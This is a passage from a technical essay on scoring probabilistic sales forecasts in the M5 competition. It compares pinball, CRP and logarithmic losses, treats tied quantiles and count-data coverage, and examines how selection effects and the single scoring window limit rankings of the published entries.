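Ordinary distributions can differ widely within these ranges. For example, two negative binomial distributions, one with mean 1.65 and variance 3.14 and the other with mean 1.40 and variance 3.22, both have exactly the nine quantiles of Forecast A. The first gives a 31% chance of no sales and the second gives 41%, so their losses on a day without sales are 1.18 and 0.90.

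The CRP loss doesn't require a density, so it works when sales are zero, but the nine quantiles don't determine it either. If nothing sells, Forecast A's average pinball loss is exactly 0.188, while its CRP loss could be anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.96, ignoring what the forecast implies about sales above nine units.

### Why a density fails at zero

An item's sales have no density at zero, because a density is the slope of the CDF, and the CDF jumps there from 0 to the probability of selling nothing. Statisticians call a single value with positive probability an atom. In a submission, an atom can appear as equal quantiles at neighbouring probability levels. Forecast A's 0.005 and 0.25 quantiles are equal, so the density there would have to be infinite to fit 24.5% of the probability into zero width.

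An analyst can avoid the infinity by spreading the atom over a narrow strip, but the loss then depends on the strip's width. Suppose an entrant gives zero sales a probability of 0.3. If the strip is one unit wide, the density is 0.3 and the logarithmic loss on a day without sales is 1.2. If it is a hundredth of a unit wide, the density is 30 and the loss is −3.4. At a millionth of a unit the loss is −12.6, and it keeps falling without limit as the strip narrows. A second entrant who gives zero sales a probability of only 0.05, but spreads it over a thousandth of a unit, has a loss of −3.9. That beats the −3.4 the first entrant gets with a hundredth of a unit, even if the true probability is 0.3.

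This can happen without any attempt to exploit the loss. At aggregation level 12, the factors fitted by Nasios and Vogklis turn a median of 1 into values of 0.005 and 0.055 units for the two lowest quantiles, although their final forecasts also mixed in quantiles of past sales. An exponential tail through these two points has a density of 0.137 at zero, which gives a loss of 1.99. If both quantiles were ten times smaller, the loss would be −0.31. That change would make no practical difference to stocking a shelf, and it would reduce the average pinball loss by only about 0.006.

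### What discarding tied forecasts would do

Buchweitz and colleagues discarded Covid-19 forecasts with tied or crossed quantiles. They don't say how many forecasts this removed or whether they did the same for M5, so a reader would have to check their code. This matters because the same rule would remove most of the M5 item forecasts.

Quantiles can also tie for items that rarely have zero sales. Two neighbouring quantiles are equal whenever the cumulative probability reaches both of their levels at the same number of units. For the 0.165 and 0.25 quantiles, this can happen when a single number of units has a probability above 8.5%. A Poisson forecast with a mean of six units gives only a 0.2% chance of selling nothing, yet its 0.165 and 0.25 quantiles are both 4, and its 0.75 and 0.835 quantiles are both 8.

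In Kolassa's benchmark forecasts based on past quantiles, 80% of the 0.975 quantiles were six units or fewer. In those cases, the eight quantiles up to 0.975 can take only seven different whole-number values, from 0 to 6, so at least two must be equal.

Buchweitz and colleagues averaged ranks over forecasting tasks without revenue weights, so the mix of series affects their result. Item-store series make up 71% of the 42,840 series. If discarding removed only the intermittent and lumpy ones, 15,399 series would remain, and the item-store share would fall to 20%. Many series at aggregation levels 10 and 11 would have ties too. In the extreme case, only the 154 series at levels 1 to 9 would be left, and the comparison would cover only totals while seeming to cover all of Walmart's items.

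The mix would also differ between entrants. De Rezende and colleagues, who had the best score on single items, took their quantiles from simulated whole-number sales, so they would lose most of their item forecasts. An entrant who submitted 0.005 and 0.055 instead of two zeros would keep those forecasts. The two entrants would then have average ranks over different series, for a reason unrelated to forecast quality.

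Whether the rule discards a forecast can depend on how confident the forecast is. Take two forecasts with a mean of 8.5 units, one Poisson and one negative binomial with twice the variance. The rule would discard the Poisson forecast, because its 0.165 and 0.25 quantiles are both 6, and keep the negative binomial forecast, because its nine quantiles all differ. For slower sellers the effect can reverse, since a wider forecast often puts more probability on zero. The rule could therefore interfere with Buchweitz and colleagues' comparison of cautious and confident forecasters.

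### Ways to keep the tied forecasts

The most natural fix is to treat sales as counts and score the probability of each whole number. A probability can't exceed 1, so the logarithmic loss can't fall below zero and nobody gains from a narrow strip. The analyst still has to choose the probabilities, for example by fitting a negative binomial distribution to the nine quantiles. That choice alone can change the loss by 0.28 on a day without sales, as the two distributions behind Forecast A show. The analyst also needs a rule for fractional quantiles, because whole-number sales can't have a quantile of 0.4 units, and rounding it down or up changes the forecast.

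Reporting bounds avoids the choice. The bounds separate some forecasts, but they are often too wide to be useful. If another entrant's forecast has a median of 0 and a 0.75 quantile of 1, its probability of no sales is at least 0.5, and its logarithmic loss is certainly lower than Forecast A's when nothing sells. But if one unit sells on a single day, Forecast A's loss on that day has no upper limit, and neither does its average loss over the 28 days.

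Bounds work better for the narrower question of whether anything sells at all. Damato and colleagues scored their Gaussian-process models on this question with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a sale and the outcome (1 for a sale, 0 for none). Forecast A's Brier score on a day without sales lies between 0.25 and 0.56. On the M5 data, their models averaged 0.20 and plain quantiles of past sales averaged 0.23. That gap of 0.03 is small compared with the 0.31 range for a single forecast, so bounds would rarely show which of two good entrants scored better.

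Adding random noise is another common way to break ties, and its effect depends on where the analyst adds it. If the analyst adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each outcome, and spreads each whole number's probability evenly between that number and the next, the logarithmic loss is the same as when scoring the probabilities directly. Adding small random numbers to the tied quantiles is a bad idea, because the analyst's choice of noise then determines the score. If the noise spreads Forecast A's four zeros over a tenth of a unit, the average density between them is 2.45 and the loss there is about −0.9. Over a thousandth of a unit, the loss is about −5.5.

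Crossed quantiles are easier to repair. Suppose a submission has a 0.975 quantile of 7 units and a 0.995 quantile of 6. No distribution has such quantiles, but putting them in order gives 6 and 7. For any two crossed quantiles, swapping them lowers the sum of their pinball losses by

(difference between the probability levels) × (difference between the quantiles),

whatever the outcome. Here that is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Sorting therefore always improves the official score of a crossed forecast, usually by very little, which supports Vermorel's view that crossings are inconsequential. The logarithmic loss may change much more, because the gap between the two sorted values sets the thickness of the upper tail. An analyst who sorts should still calculate the WSPL from the original order, since that is the forecast the entrant submitted. Sorting does nothing for ties.

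Restricting the comparison to aggregation levels 1 to 9 removes most of the problem, since the larger totals behave almost like continuous outcomes. This leaves 154 series and 4,312 forecasts per entrant, but the results can't support conclusions about single items. That limitation is acceptable in a study of how loss functions rank forecasters, provided it is presented as a study of totals.

The pinball loss gives one definite score from the nine submitted quantiles, even when some are tied. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains scoring methods suited to forecasts of this kind. For single items, the pinball loss is the safest choice, but it can't show how the logarithmic loss would have ranked the same entrants. An analyst who needs that comparison should score probabilities of whole numbers, try at least two ways of filling in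 the missing probabilities, and report whether the ranking changes.

### Checking coverage when sales are counts

A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes fall below the quantiles about as often as the probability levels imply. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that for continuous outcomes, intervals from calibrated forecasts contain the stated share of outcomes. With counts, even perfect quantiles fail this test, because the CDF usually jumps past the probability level.

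The item from the first section, which sells 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, shows the effect. All the quantiles in this table are correct:

| Probability level | True quantile | Outcomes below it | Outcomes at or below it | Ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 70% | 100% | 85% |

The forecaster looks too cautious if the analyst counts outcomes at or below the quantile as covered, and can look overconfident if only outcomes below it count. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines coverage as the share of outcomes below the quantile, so every quantile forecast of zero has 0% coverage. The 2025 paper by Damato and colleagues counts ties as covered, so coverage can't fall below the share of zeros, and the low quantiles cover too much.

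*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) counts each tie as half, which equals the expected coverage when a coin toss settles ties. This works well when the counts are large and ties are rare, but it isn't fair for slow sellers, as the last column shows. If an item has a 40% chance of no sales, a correct 0.005 quantile of zero would have a coverage of 20%.

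The randomised probability integral transform divides the ties correctly. After each outcome *y*, the analyst draws a number uniformly at random between *F*(*y* − 1) and *F*(*y*), the forecast CDF just before and at the outcome. For the example item, the draw is between 0 and 0.3 if nothing sells, between 0.3 and 0.7 if one unit sells, and between 0.7 and 1 if two sell. If the forecasts are right, the draws are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so exactly 25% of them are expected to fall below 0.25. However, the transform needs both CDF values. For Forecast A on a day without sales, the upper end of the draw could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, so the test would depend on how the analyst converts the quantiles to a CDF as well as on the forecast.

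Coverage can be calculated both ways directly from the submitted file. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) states that the share of outcomes strictly below the quantile should not exceed the probability level, and that the share at or below it should not be less than that level. Every row of the table meets both conditions.

Passing is weak evidence when zeros are common. If 68% of outcomes were zero, as in the historical item-store data, a forecaster who submitted zero for everything would have 0% of outcomes below each quantile and 68% at or below it. The forecaster would pass at all five probability levels from 0.005 to 0.5 and fail only from 0.75 upwards. Checking each demand type separately would reveal the problem at a lower level. Smooth items have zero sales on fewer than 24% of days, so zero forecasts for them should fail at 0.25.

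Grouping items by demand type also shows that the discreteness of sales counts doesn't explain every coverage error. Islam and Mohammed built 95% prediction bands for the M5 items around their year-ago baseline. The bands contained 86% of outcomes for smooth items, 79% for intermittent items and 68% for lumpy ones. Correct central intervals for counts contain at least the stated share of outcomes, so these bands were too narrow, especially for lumpy items.

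Forecasters with correct coverage can still differ in accuracy. On the M5 data, Damato and colleagues found correct coverage at probability level 0.95 for one of their Gaussian-process models, for the quantiles of past sales and for an exponential smoothing model. Their scaled pinball losses at that level were 1.16, 1.39 and 1.97, respectively. A forecaster can cover 95% of outcomes overall by setting the quantile too high on quiet days and too low on busy ones, and the pinball loss penalises both errors.

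## How the choice of loss function changes the ranking

Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the published M5 entries twice, once by logarithmic loss and once by CRP loss. Entrants whose forecast distributions had high variance did better under logarithmic loss, while those whose distributions had low variance did better under CRP loss. Both losses are proper, so a forecaster who knew the true distribution could expect to do best under either one by submitting it. The rankings differ because no entrant knew the true distribution and the two losses penalise the resulting errors differently.

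### Logarithmic loss and CRP loss

For a forecast with density *f* and CDF *F*, and an outcome *y*, the two losses are

logarithmic loss = −ln *f*(*y*),

CRP loss = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 at and above the outcome and 0 below it. For sales counts, the probability of *y* replaces the density, and the integral becomes a sum over whole numbers.

The logarithmic loss depends only on the density at the value that occurred. If one forecast gives the outcome a tenth of the density that another does, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 higher, regardless of how many units the store sold. Bosse (2025) warns in *Scoring rules in scoringutils* that a few extreme outcomes can therefore dominate the average. The CRP loss uses the whole CDF and accounts for how far the forecast is from the outcome. It is measured in units sold and equals the absolute error when a forecast puts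 all its probability on one number.

The logarithmic loss and the CRP loss can rank two forecasts differently on a single outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, when the outcome is 190. The first forecast has the lower logarithmic loss, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider distribution gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has the lower weighted interval score, which approximates the CRP loss, at 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a planner using the 95% quantile would have prepared 128 beds with the second forecast and only 118 with the first.

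### How CRP loss relates to the official score

The CRP loss is twice the pinball loss integrated over all probability levels:

CRP loss = 2 × ∫ (pinball loss at *p*) d*p*, for *p* from 0 to 1.

For a value *x* above the outcome, the quantile forecast exceeds *x* at every probability level *p* above *F*(*x*), and each of those levels contributes 1 − *p* to the pinball loss per unit of excess. Twice the integral of 1 − *p* from *F*(*x*) to 1 is (1 − *F*(*x*))², which is the squared gap in the definition of the CRP loss. For *x* below the outcome, twice the integral of *p* from 0 to *F*(*x*) gives *F*(*x*)² in the same way.

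An average over many evenly spaced probability levels therefore approximates half the CRP loss, but the nine M5 levels are unevenly spaced. For each M5 level, the table compares the share of the range from 0 to 1 that is nearest to that level with the level's weight in the official average.

| Probability levels | Weight in the official average | Share of the probability range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.995 | 22% | 3% |
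| 0.025 and 0.975 | 22% | 16% |
| 0.165 and 0.835 | 22% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 22% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |

The four outermost quantile levels get 44% of the weight in the average pinball loss but represent only 19% of the probability range. If 4,500 units sell on a day covered by Forecast B, twice its average pinball loss is 153, while its CRP loss is about 246 (interpolating linearly between the quantiles). Weighting the nine pinball losses by their shares of the range instead of equally raises the 153 to 236, much closer to the CRP loss.

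The official score is thus related to the CRP loss but gives more weight to the tails. With the weights in the last column, the four outermost levels would have accounted for about 4% of the loss for the entry by de Rezende and colleagues, instead of 11%.

### The M5 comparison

Buchweitz and colleagues converted each set of nine quantiles into a density and a CDF. For each loss, they ranked the entrants on each forecasting task, divided each rank by the number of forecasters to put it between 0 and 1, and averaged these standardised ranks for each entrant. They also ranked the entrants by forecast variance, so a high-variance entrant is one whose distributions were usually wider than its rivals' for the same sales.

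Their figure shows the ranking by logarithmic loss on the left and by CRP loss on the right. The entrants with the highest variance clearly move down from left to right, and those with the lowest variance move up.

The same paper compares the rankings of ten leading forecasters of American Covid-19 deaths under CRP loss and logarithmic loss. Of the four forecasters with the highest variance, none ranked lower under logarithmic loss than under CRP loss, and on average they ranked 2 places higher. Of the four with the lowest variance, none ranked higher under logarithmic loss, and on average they ranked 1.75 places lower. The largest possible average shift for four forecasters out of ten is six places, so the choice of loss changed the order noticeably but did not reverse it.

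In another comparison, Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models. Two related models had fairly good CRP losses but exceptionally poor logarithmic losses, because their central forecasts were accurate but their distributions were too narrow and their tails too thin. The same three models were best under every score. Changing the loss can therefore greatly affect how an overconfident forecaster compares with others without changing the top of the ranking.

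### Why CRP loss is easier on narrow forecasts

A scale family is a set of distributions that are stretched or compressed versions of one another, such as all normal distributions with mean zero. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that a forecast in the same scale family as the true distribution has a higher expected CRP loss when its spread is *a* times too large than when it is *a* times too small.

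The proof has two steps. The excess CRP loss is the expected loss above that of a perfect forecast, and it equals

∫ (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))² d*x*,

where *G* is the true CDF. Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves this unchanged, so forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 costs as much as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. The second case is the same as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1, except that everything is stretched to twice the width, which doubles the area between the curves. Doubling the spread therefore costs exactly twice as much as halving it. For an error by a factor of *a*, the ratio is *a*.

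Stretching the forecast and the truth together does not change the excess logarithmic loss, but swapping them does. For a normal forecast with the correct mean, a true standard deviation of 1 and a forecast standard deviation of *s*, the excess is

ln *s* + 1/(2*s*²) − 1/2.

Doubling the spread raises the loss by 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318, and halving it raises the loss by −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.807. Halving is worse because of the second term. When the forecaster's standard deviation is half as long, outcomes are twice as many standard deviations away, and the loss squares that distance.

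The next table gives the excess losses for large and moderate errors. Its last column uses the pinball loss at the nine M5 probability levels for the same forecasts.

| Forecast standard deviation (truth is 1) | Excess logarithmic loss | Excess CRP loss | Excess average pinball loss, M5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0.0037 |
| 1.25 | 0.043 | 0.0078 | 0.0040 |
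| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 | 0.043 |

Under CRP loss, a forecast with half the true spread scores as well as one with 1.66 times the true spread. Under logarithmic loss, it scores only as well as one with about 3.5 times the true spread. These preferences, for narrow forecasts under CRP loss and wide ones under logarithmic loss, are much weaker when errors are moderate. The M5 average also favours narrow forecasts, but less than CRP loss does, because its extra weight on the outer quantiles penalises overconfidence. It is almost neutral when the error is 25%.

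Buchweitz and colleagues also tested the effect on summer temperature maxima from 30 climate models. At each of 3,055 places, they shifted the model's distribution to match the observed mean, so that only its spread and shape could be wrong. When they replaced spreads that were too large with ones that were too small by the same factor, the average excess CRP loss fell for all 30 models. When they did the reverse, the average excess logarithmic loss fell for all 30. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the M5 ranking, because the test changes only the spread of each forecast.

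### Where logarithmic loss behaves differently

Whether logarithmic loss favors wide forecasts depends on the family of distributions. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it does for the normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull scale families, among others. For the Cauchy distribution, overstating and understating the scale by the same factor give the same loss. For the inverse gamma distribution, which describes the reciprocal of a gamma variable, understating the scale gives the lower loss.

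The Poisson distribution is more relevant to the M5 items. Doubling the mean of a Poisson forecast also doubles its variance. If true sales average one unit a day, a forecast mean of two units gives an excess logarithmic loss of 0.307, and a mean of half a unit gives 0.193. The excess CRP losses are 0.240 and 0.092. Both losses are smaller for the lower forecast, which also has the lower variance. The two losses can therefore rank forecasts in the same order for slow sellers, and a result about store totals may not hold for single items.

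### What counts as an equal error

Doubling and halving are equal errors on a ratio scale. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, instead calls two forecasts' errors equal when one forecast adds some function to the true density and the other subtracts it. The CRP loss ranks these two forecasts equally, because their CDFs differ from the true CDF by the same amount in opposite directions, and the loss squares the difference.

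A forecast that halves the standard deviation of a normal distribution illustrates the difference between the definitions. Its mirror image in Machete's sense has two humps, no density at the centre and a standard deviation of 1.32. Both forecasts have the same excess CRP loss, 0.046. The mirror image has the lower excess logarithmic loss, about 0.71 against 0.81 for the original forecast.

The definition matters for other losses too. The quadratic loss is ∫ *f*(*x*)² d*x* − 2*f*(*y*), and the spherical loss is −*f*(*y*) divided by the square root of ∫ *f*(*x*)² d*x*. The table shows which of two equally wrong forecasts has the lower value of each loss.

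| Loss | Spread too large or too small by the same factor | Same error added to or subtracted from the density |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Wider, in most families studied | More uncertain |
| CRP | Narrower | No preference |
| Quadratic | Wider | No preference |
| Spherical | No preference | Less uncertain |

(The last column applies under Machete's conditions on the true density and the error.)

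The two sets of results are compatible. CRP loss favors overconfidence when the forecaster gets the shape of the distribution right but misjudges its spread by a multiplicative factor, but not in every case. This condition reasonably describes many sales forecasts, since several M5 teams estimated a central value first and the width around it separately.

Reweighting the CRP loss can't make it balance errors in both level and spread. An analyst can multiply the squared gap at each value *x* by a weight, and a weight of 1/*x* gives the same loss to forecasts spread by the same factor. But a forecast that is 100 units too high then receives a smaller loss than one that is 100 units too low. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weight, apart from zero everywhere, balances both kinds of error.

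### Why properness does not settle the ranking

A proper loss guarantees only that the true distribution has the lowest expected loss, not that wrong forecasts will be ranked in a particular order. If one entrant's standard deviation is twice the true value and another's is half of it, different proper losses can rank them differently, as the normal-distribution example shows. Patton, an econometrician, concludes that the ranking of point forecasts also generally depends on the choice of suitable loss when models are wrong, when forecasters have to estimate their parameters, or when they have different information.

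The two losses would still rank the entrants differently with more data. Having 28,000 days instead of 28 would only bring each entrant's average loss closer to its expected value.

The asymmetry can also reward forecasters for submitting something other than their best estimate. Buchweitz and colleagues study a forecaster who knows the past distribution perfectly but suspects that the spread will change. The forecaster considers a rise and a fall by the same factor equally likely. Suppose the past standard deviation is 1 and the future one will be either 2 or 0.5. The forecaster submits a normal distribution with the correct mean and must choose its standard deviation.

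| Loss | Best standard deviation to submit | Reduction in expected loss compared with submitting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| CRP | 1.15 | 0.002 |

Both losses reward a wider forecast here, even though the CRP loss favoured the narrow forecast when the truth was fixed. If the forecaster submits a standard deviation of 1, the excess CRP loss is 0.092 when the future standard deviation is 2 and 0.046 when it is 0.5, so the forecaster gains by submitting a larger value. With an exponential distribution, however, the quadratic loss rewards a narrower forecast.

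Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging and present it as a limit on the usual claim that proper losses encourage honesty. The word is debatable, because a forecaster who expects the spread to change doesn't believe in a standard deviation of 1. The honest forecast is an equal mixture of the two possible normal distributions, and a proper loss rewards that mixture most. The mixture's standard deviation is 1.46, the same value that logarithmic loss rewards in the table. The example is most convincing as advice to forecasters who know that conditions may change but can't say how, and who have to submit a distribution of a standard shape.

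If M5 teams suspected that the future would be less predictable than their validation data, widening their intervals was sensible. The best amount of widening depended on the loss, which they knew would be the WSPL.

### Averaging over series of different sizes

Loss functions also differ in how much weight they give large series. Buchweitz and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, Glenn and Bob, who are equally skilled on different tasks. In the numerical version below, the true standard deviation is 1 unit for a small series and 10 units for a large one. Glenn overstates the first by 25% and doubles the second, while Bob doubles the first and overstates the second by 25%.

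| Forecaster | Forecast for the small series | Forecast for the large series | Total excess logarithmic loss | Total excess CRP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn | 1.25 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Bob | 2 | 12.5 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Logarithmic loss ranks Bob and Glenn equally. CRP loss makes Bob the clear winner because the same proportional error adds ten times as much loss on the large series as on the small series. Quadratic loss would make Glenn the winner because the excess loss from the same proportional error shrinks as the scale grows.

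Missing forecasts can have a similar effect. Suppose Glenn and Bob submit identical forecasts for the small series, and only Glenn forecasts the large one, with the same proportional error. Bob then has the lower average CRP loss. Every published M5 entry covers all the series, so this would happen only if the analyst discarded some forecasts.

The official M5 scale largely corrects for differences in size between series, and ranking within each task removes their effect altogether, so these differences can't explain the shifts in ranking that Buchweitz and colleagues found.

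The official scale is one number for all 28 days of a series, so it doesn't correct for differences between days. If a store's Saturday sales have twice the standard deviation of its Tuesday sales, the same proportional error in spread counts twice as much on Saturday. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that CRP loss gives more importance to observations with large uncertainty, which can produce unintuitive rankings. They propose a scaled CRP loss that avoids this and, like the original, can be computed without a density.

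Giving large series more influence is sometimes right. Bracher and colleagues argue that a score should penalize forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A retailer could make the same argument about units of stock. The argument is weaker when the large series is a total of the small ones, because the score then counts the same units again at a coarser aggregation level.

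Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring is another way to measure relative errors. Bosse (2024) did this with data from the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub, and the ranking of forecasters changed. The transformation affects the CRP loss but not the ranking by logarithmic loss, because every forecaster's logarithmic loss on a given outcome changes by the same amount. Since zero has no logarithm, M5 sales would need an adjustment first, such as adding one unit to all of them. The size of that adjustment would affect the results for slow sellers.

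### Does the theorem explain the M5 ranking?

The M5 result is in the direction the theorem suggests, and it compares each entrant's rank under one loss with the same entrant's rank under the other. Better central forecasts should help an entrant under both losses, so general skill is unlikely to explain a difference between its two ranks. Even so, applying the theorem to the ranking requires several further steps.

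The theorem concerns a forecast's spread relative to the true spread, while the experiment compares the entrants' spreads with each other. An entrant with high variance may have the correct spread, and its rivals' forecasts may be too narrow. If two forecasts differ only in spread and both are too wide, the narrower one scores better under both losses. The two losses can therefore rank a pair of forecasts differently on average only if one is too wide and the other too narrow, or if they differ in some other way, such as in their central values. The figure doesn't show which entrants' forecasts were too wide or too narrow.

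Using ranks causes a larger difficulty, because the theorem concerns average losses. In one example, the true standard deviation is 1, and two normal forecasts with the correct mean are ranked on each outcome separately. One forecast is too narrow and the other is too wide by the same factor.

| Standard deviations of the two forecasts | Narrow forecast ranks first by logarithmic loss | Narrow forecast ranks first by CRP loss |
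|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.25 | 67% of outcomes | 60% of outcomes |
| 0.5 and 2 | 61% of outcomes | 63% of outcomes |

The narrow forecast has the better average rank in all four cells, although the wide one has the lower average logarithmic loss in both rows. As in the simulation by Corani and colleagues, ranks don't reflect how much loss the narrow forecast incurs on its few large misses. In the first row, switching from logarithmic to CRP loss helps the wide forecast, the opposite of what happened in M5.

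So the M5 result doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Differences between the entrants' central forecasts could produce it. When an outcome lies far from two forecasts, CRP loss tends to rank the nearer one first, while logarithmic loss tends to rank the wider one first, as with the outcome of 190 above. If many outcomes lay outside the distributions of entrants with narrower forecasts, the two rankings would differ often enough to affect average ranks. Comparing average losses would test the theorem more directly.

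Ranking entrants by their unweighted average rank also changes the order under the official loss, and it moved Chiew and Choong's entry from 13th to first. Buchweitz and colleagues used average ranks for both losses, so this doesn't explain why their two lists differ. But neither list shows how the entrants would compare on average loss.

Part of the link between forecast variance and logarithmic rank may also come from the tails assumed when converting the quantiles. If an entrant's top quantiles are widely spaced, the conversion gives the forecast a thick upper tail, which raises its variance and limits its logarithmic loss after a surge in sales. The conversion affects the CRP loss too, mainly through the wide gaps between quantiles around the median.

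Finally, the entrants knew that the WSPL would decide the prizes, and many tuned their quantiles to it. A team preparing for logarithmic loss would have taken more care over rare surges and might have submitted wider tails. A team's poor logarithmic rank in M5 may therefore reflect the target it was given, and is weak evidence of how well it could have forecast under other rules. The organisers also published only the 50 entries that scored best on the WSPL, which removed entrants who might have done well under logarithmic loss but badly under the WSPL.

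With these reservations, the experiment shows that the ranking of the published entries depends on the loss function, and that the changes in ranking are related to forecast variance. It doesn't show how much of this comes from the asymmetry in the theorem.

### Choosing a loss and reporting the results

Machete argues that choosing a loss means deciding which departures from the ideal forecast one prefers. Machete considers logarithmic loss suitable for droughts, because underestimating their probability could leave a region short of water, and recommends spherical loss for extreme inflation, because overestimating its probability could cause panic buying. Bracher and colleagues also suggest that logarithmic loss may be appropriate when a single very bad forecast would have severe consequences. They prefer losses that account for distance from the outcome when outcomes are hard to predict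 and forecasters submit only quantiles.

For ranking the published M5 entries, the pinball loss at the nine submitted levels is the best main choice. The entrants knew about it in advance, it requires no conversion, and it penalizes forecasts that are moderately too wide or too narrow almost equally. CRP loss is a reasonable alternative for an analyst who wants less emphasis on the tails. Logarithmic loss is a useful second check on the large totals, where tied quantiles are rare, and it can reveal entrants who gave very little probability to something that happened.

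The analyst should choose the main loss function before looking at the rankings. Patton recommends that anyone requesting forecasts name the exact loss function in advance, because even when the quantity to forecast is specified, such as the mean, different loss functions can rank the forecasters differently. In a reanalysis of M5, an analyst who chose the loss function afterwards could unintentionally favour cautious or confident entrants.

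A ranking is easier to interpret if the analyst also reports a few other results:

- **Average losses as well as average ranks.** A good average rank with a poor average loss points to occasional large misses.
- **Spread compared with actual errors.** For the totals, the analyst can divide each squared error by the forecast variance and average the results. With correct forecasts the average should be close to 1. A value well above 1 points to forecasts that are too narrow or badly centred, and a value well below 1 to forecasts that are too wide.
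- **The contribution of the tails to the logarithmic loss.** Aggregation levels 1 to 9 have 4,312 outcomes per entrant, and about 43 of them should fall outside the outermost quantiles even if every forecast is correct. If those few outcomes decide the order of two entrants, the assumed tails are deciding it too.

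## How far differences between the published entries can be trusted

The winner's WSPL was 0.005 below the runner-up's and 0.008 below the sixth-placed entry's. Gaps this small might not hold in another month. All the scores come from the same four weeks, losses on different series tend to rise and fall together, and the organisers chose the published entries by the same scores that analysts now compare. Comparisons on single items are probably much more reliable than comparisons on totals, which carry most of the weight in the official score.

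### Selection by the score itself

Buchweitz and colleagues could compare only the 50 best of almost 900 entries, because the others were not published. A score on one window depends on both skill and luck. For example, a forecaster whose totals are usually a little too high does well in a month when sales happen to jump. Lucky entries are more likely to reach the top 50, so the published scores are on average better than the same forecasters would achieve over many windows.

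As an invented example, suppose 900 entries have long-run WSPLs, averaged over many windows, that follow a normal distribution with mean 0.200 and standard deviation 0.012. In any one window, luck moves each score up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the organisers publish the 50 lowest scores, the expected results are as follows.

| | All 900 entries | Published 50 |
|---|---|---|
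| Average score in the window | 0.200 | 0.173 |
| Average long-run WSPL | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.0134 | 0.0050 |
| Standard deviation of the long-run WSPLs | 0.0120 | 0.0067 |
| Correlation between score and long-run WSPL | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The average published entry looks 0.005 better than it is. The winner gains more from luck: its expected score is about 0.157, but its long-run WSPL is about 0.166. This 0.009 difference is slightly larger than the real gap between first and sixth place.

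Selection also makes the forecasters look more alike than they are. The spread of the published scores is less than half that of the whole field's scores, and it is also smaller than the spread of the same 50 entries' long-run WSPLs. Some entries reached the list through skill and others partly through luck, but their scores are similar. A published score is therefore a weaker guide to skill than the same score would be in the full field.

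Nobody knows how much luck affected the results of the real competition, where the field included many abandoned first attempts. An analyst can't correct for the selection of published entries without the missing submissions. Any validation forecasts in the published files would not help either, because entrants already had the sales data for that period when they finalised their entries in June 2020.

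The organisers' benchmarks are a useful reference because they were included regardless of their scores. The winner's lead over the ARIMA benchmark was about 0.051, and luck on the scale of the example would explain less than half of that lead. Luck of that size could easily account for the order of the first six entries.

### One window of 28 days

M1, M3, M4 and M5 each scored entrants on a single window, according to *The M6 forecasting competition*, whereas M6 had twelve submission dates spread over almost a year. Two studies examined how much the single window matters in M5, but only for the Accuracy track. That track's score, the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE), uses the same series, days and revenue weights as the WSPL but squares the errors of point forecasts.

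Hewamalage and colleagues tested whether the ranking of entries on one half of the data matches the ranking on the other half. They split the 30,490 item-store series at random into two equal halves, ranked the 50 best Accuracy entries on each, and calculated the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They averaged the correlation over 76 splits. In a separate test, they kept all the series and compared the first 14 days of the evaluation window with the last 14.

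| Score | Random halves of the series | First and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE, all aggregation levels | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Absolute errors with the same weights, all aggregation levels | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| WRMSSE, aggregation level 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| WRMSSE, aggregation level 5 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| WRMSSE, aggregation level 9 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| WRMSSE, aggregation level 12 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Among the five best entries, the correlation between random halves under the WRMSSE was only 0.29. The ranking on single items was much more stable than the overall ranking, across series and time.

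The second row is the most relevant to the Uncertainty track because its score divides absolute errors by the same scale as the WSPL. For median forecasts, this score would be exactly twice the median's contribution to the WSPL before averaging over the nine probability levels. The order was no more stable under this score than under the official one, so squaring the errors doesn't explain the instability.

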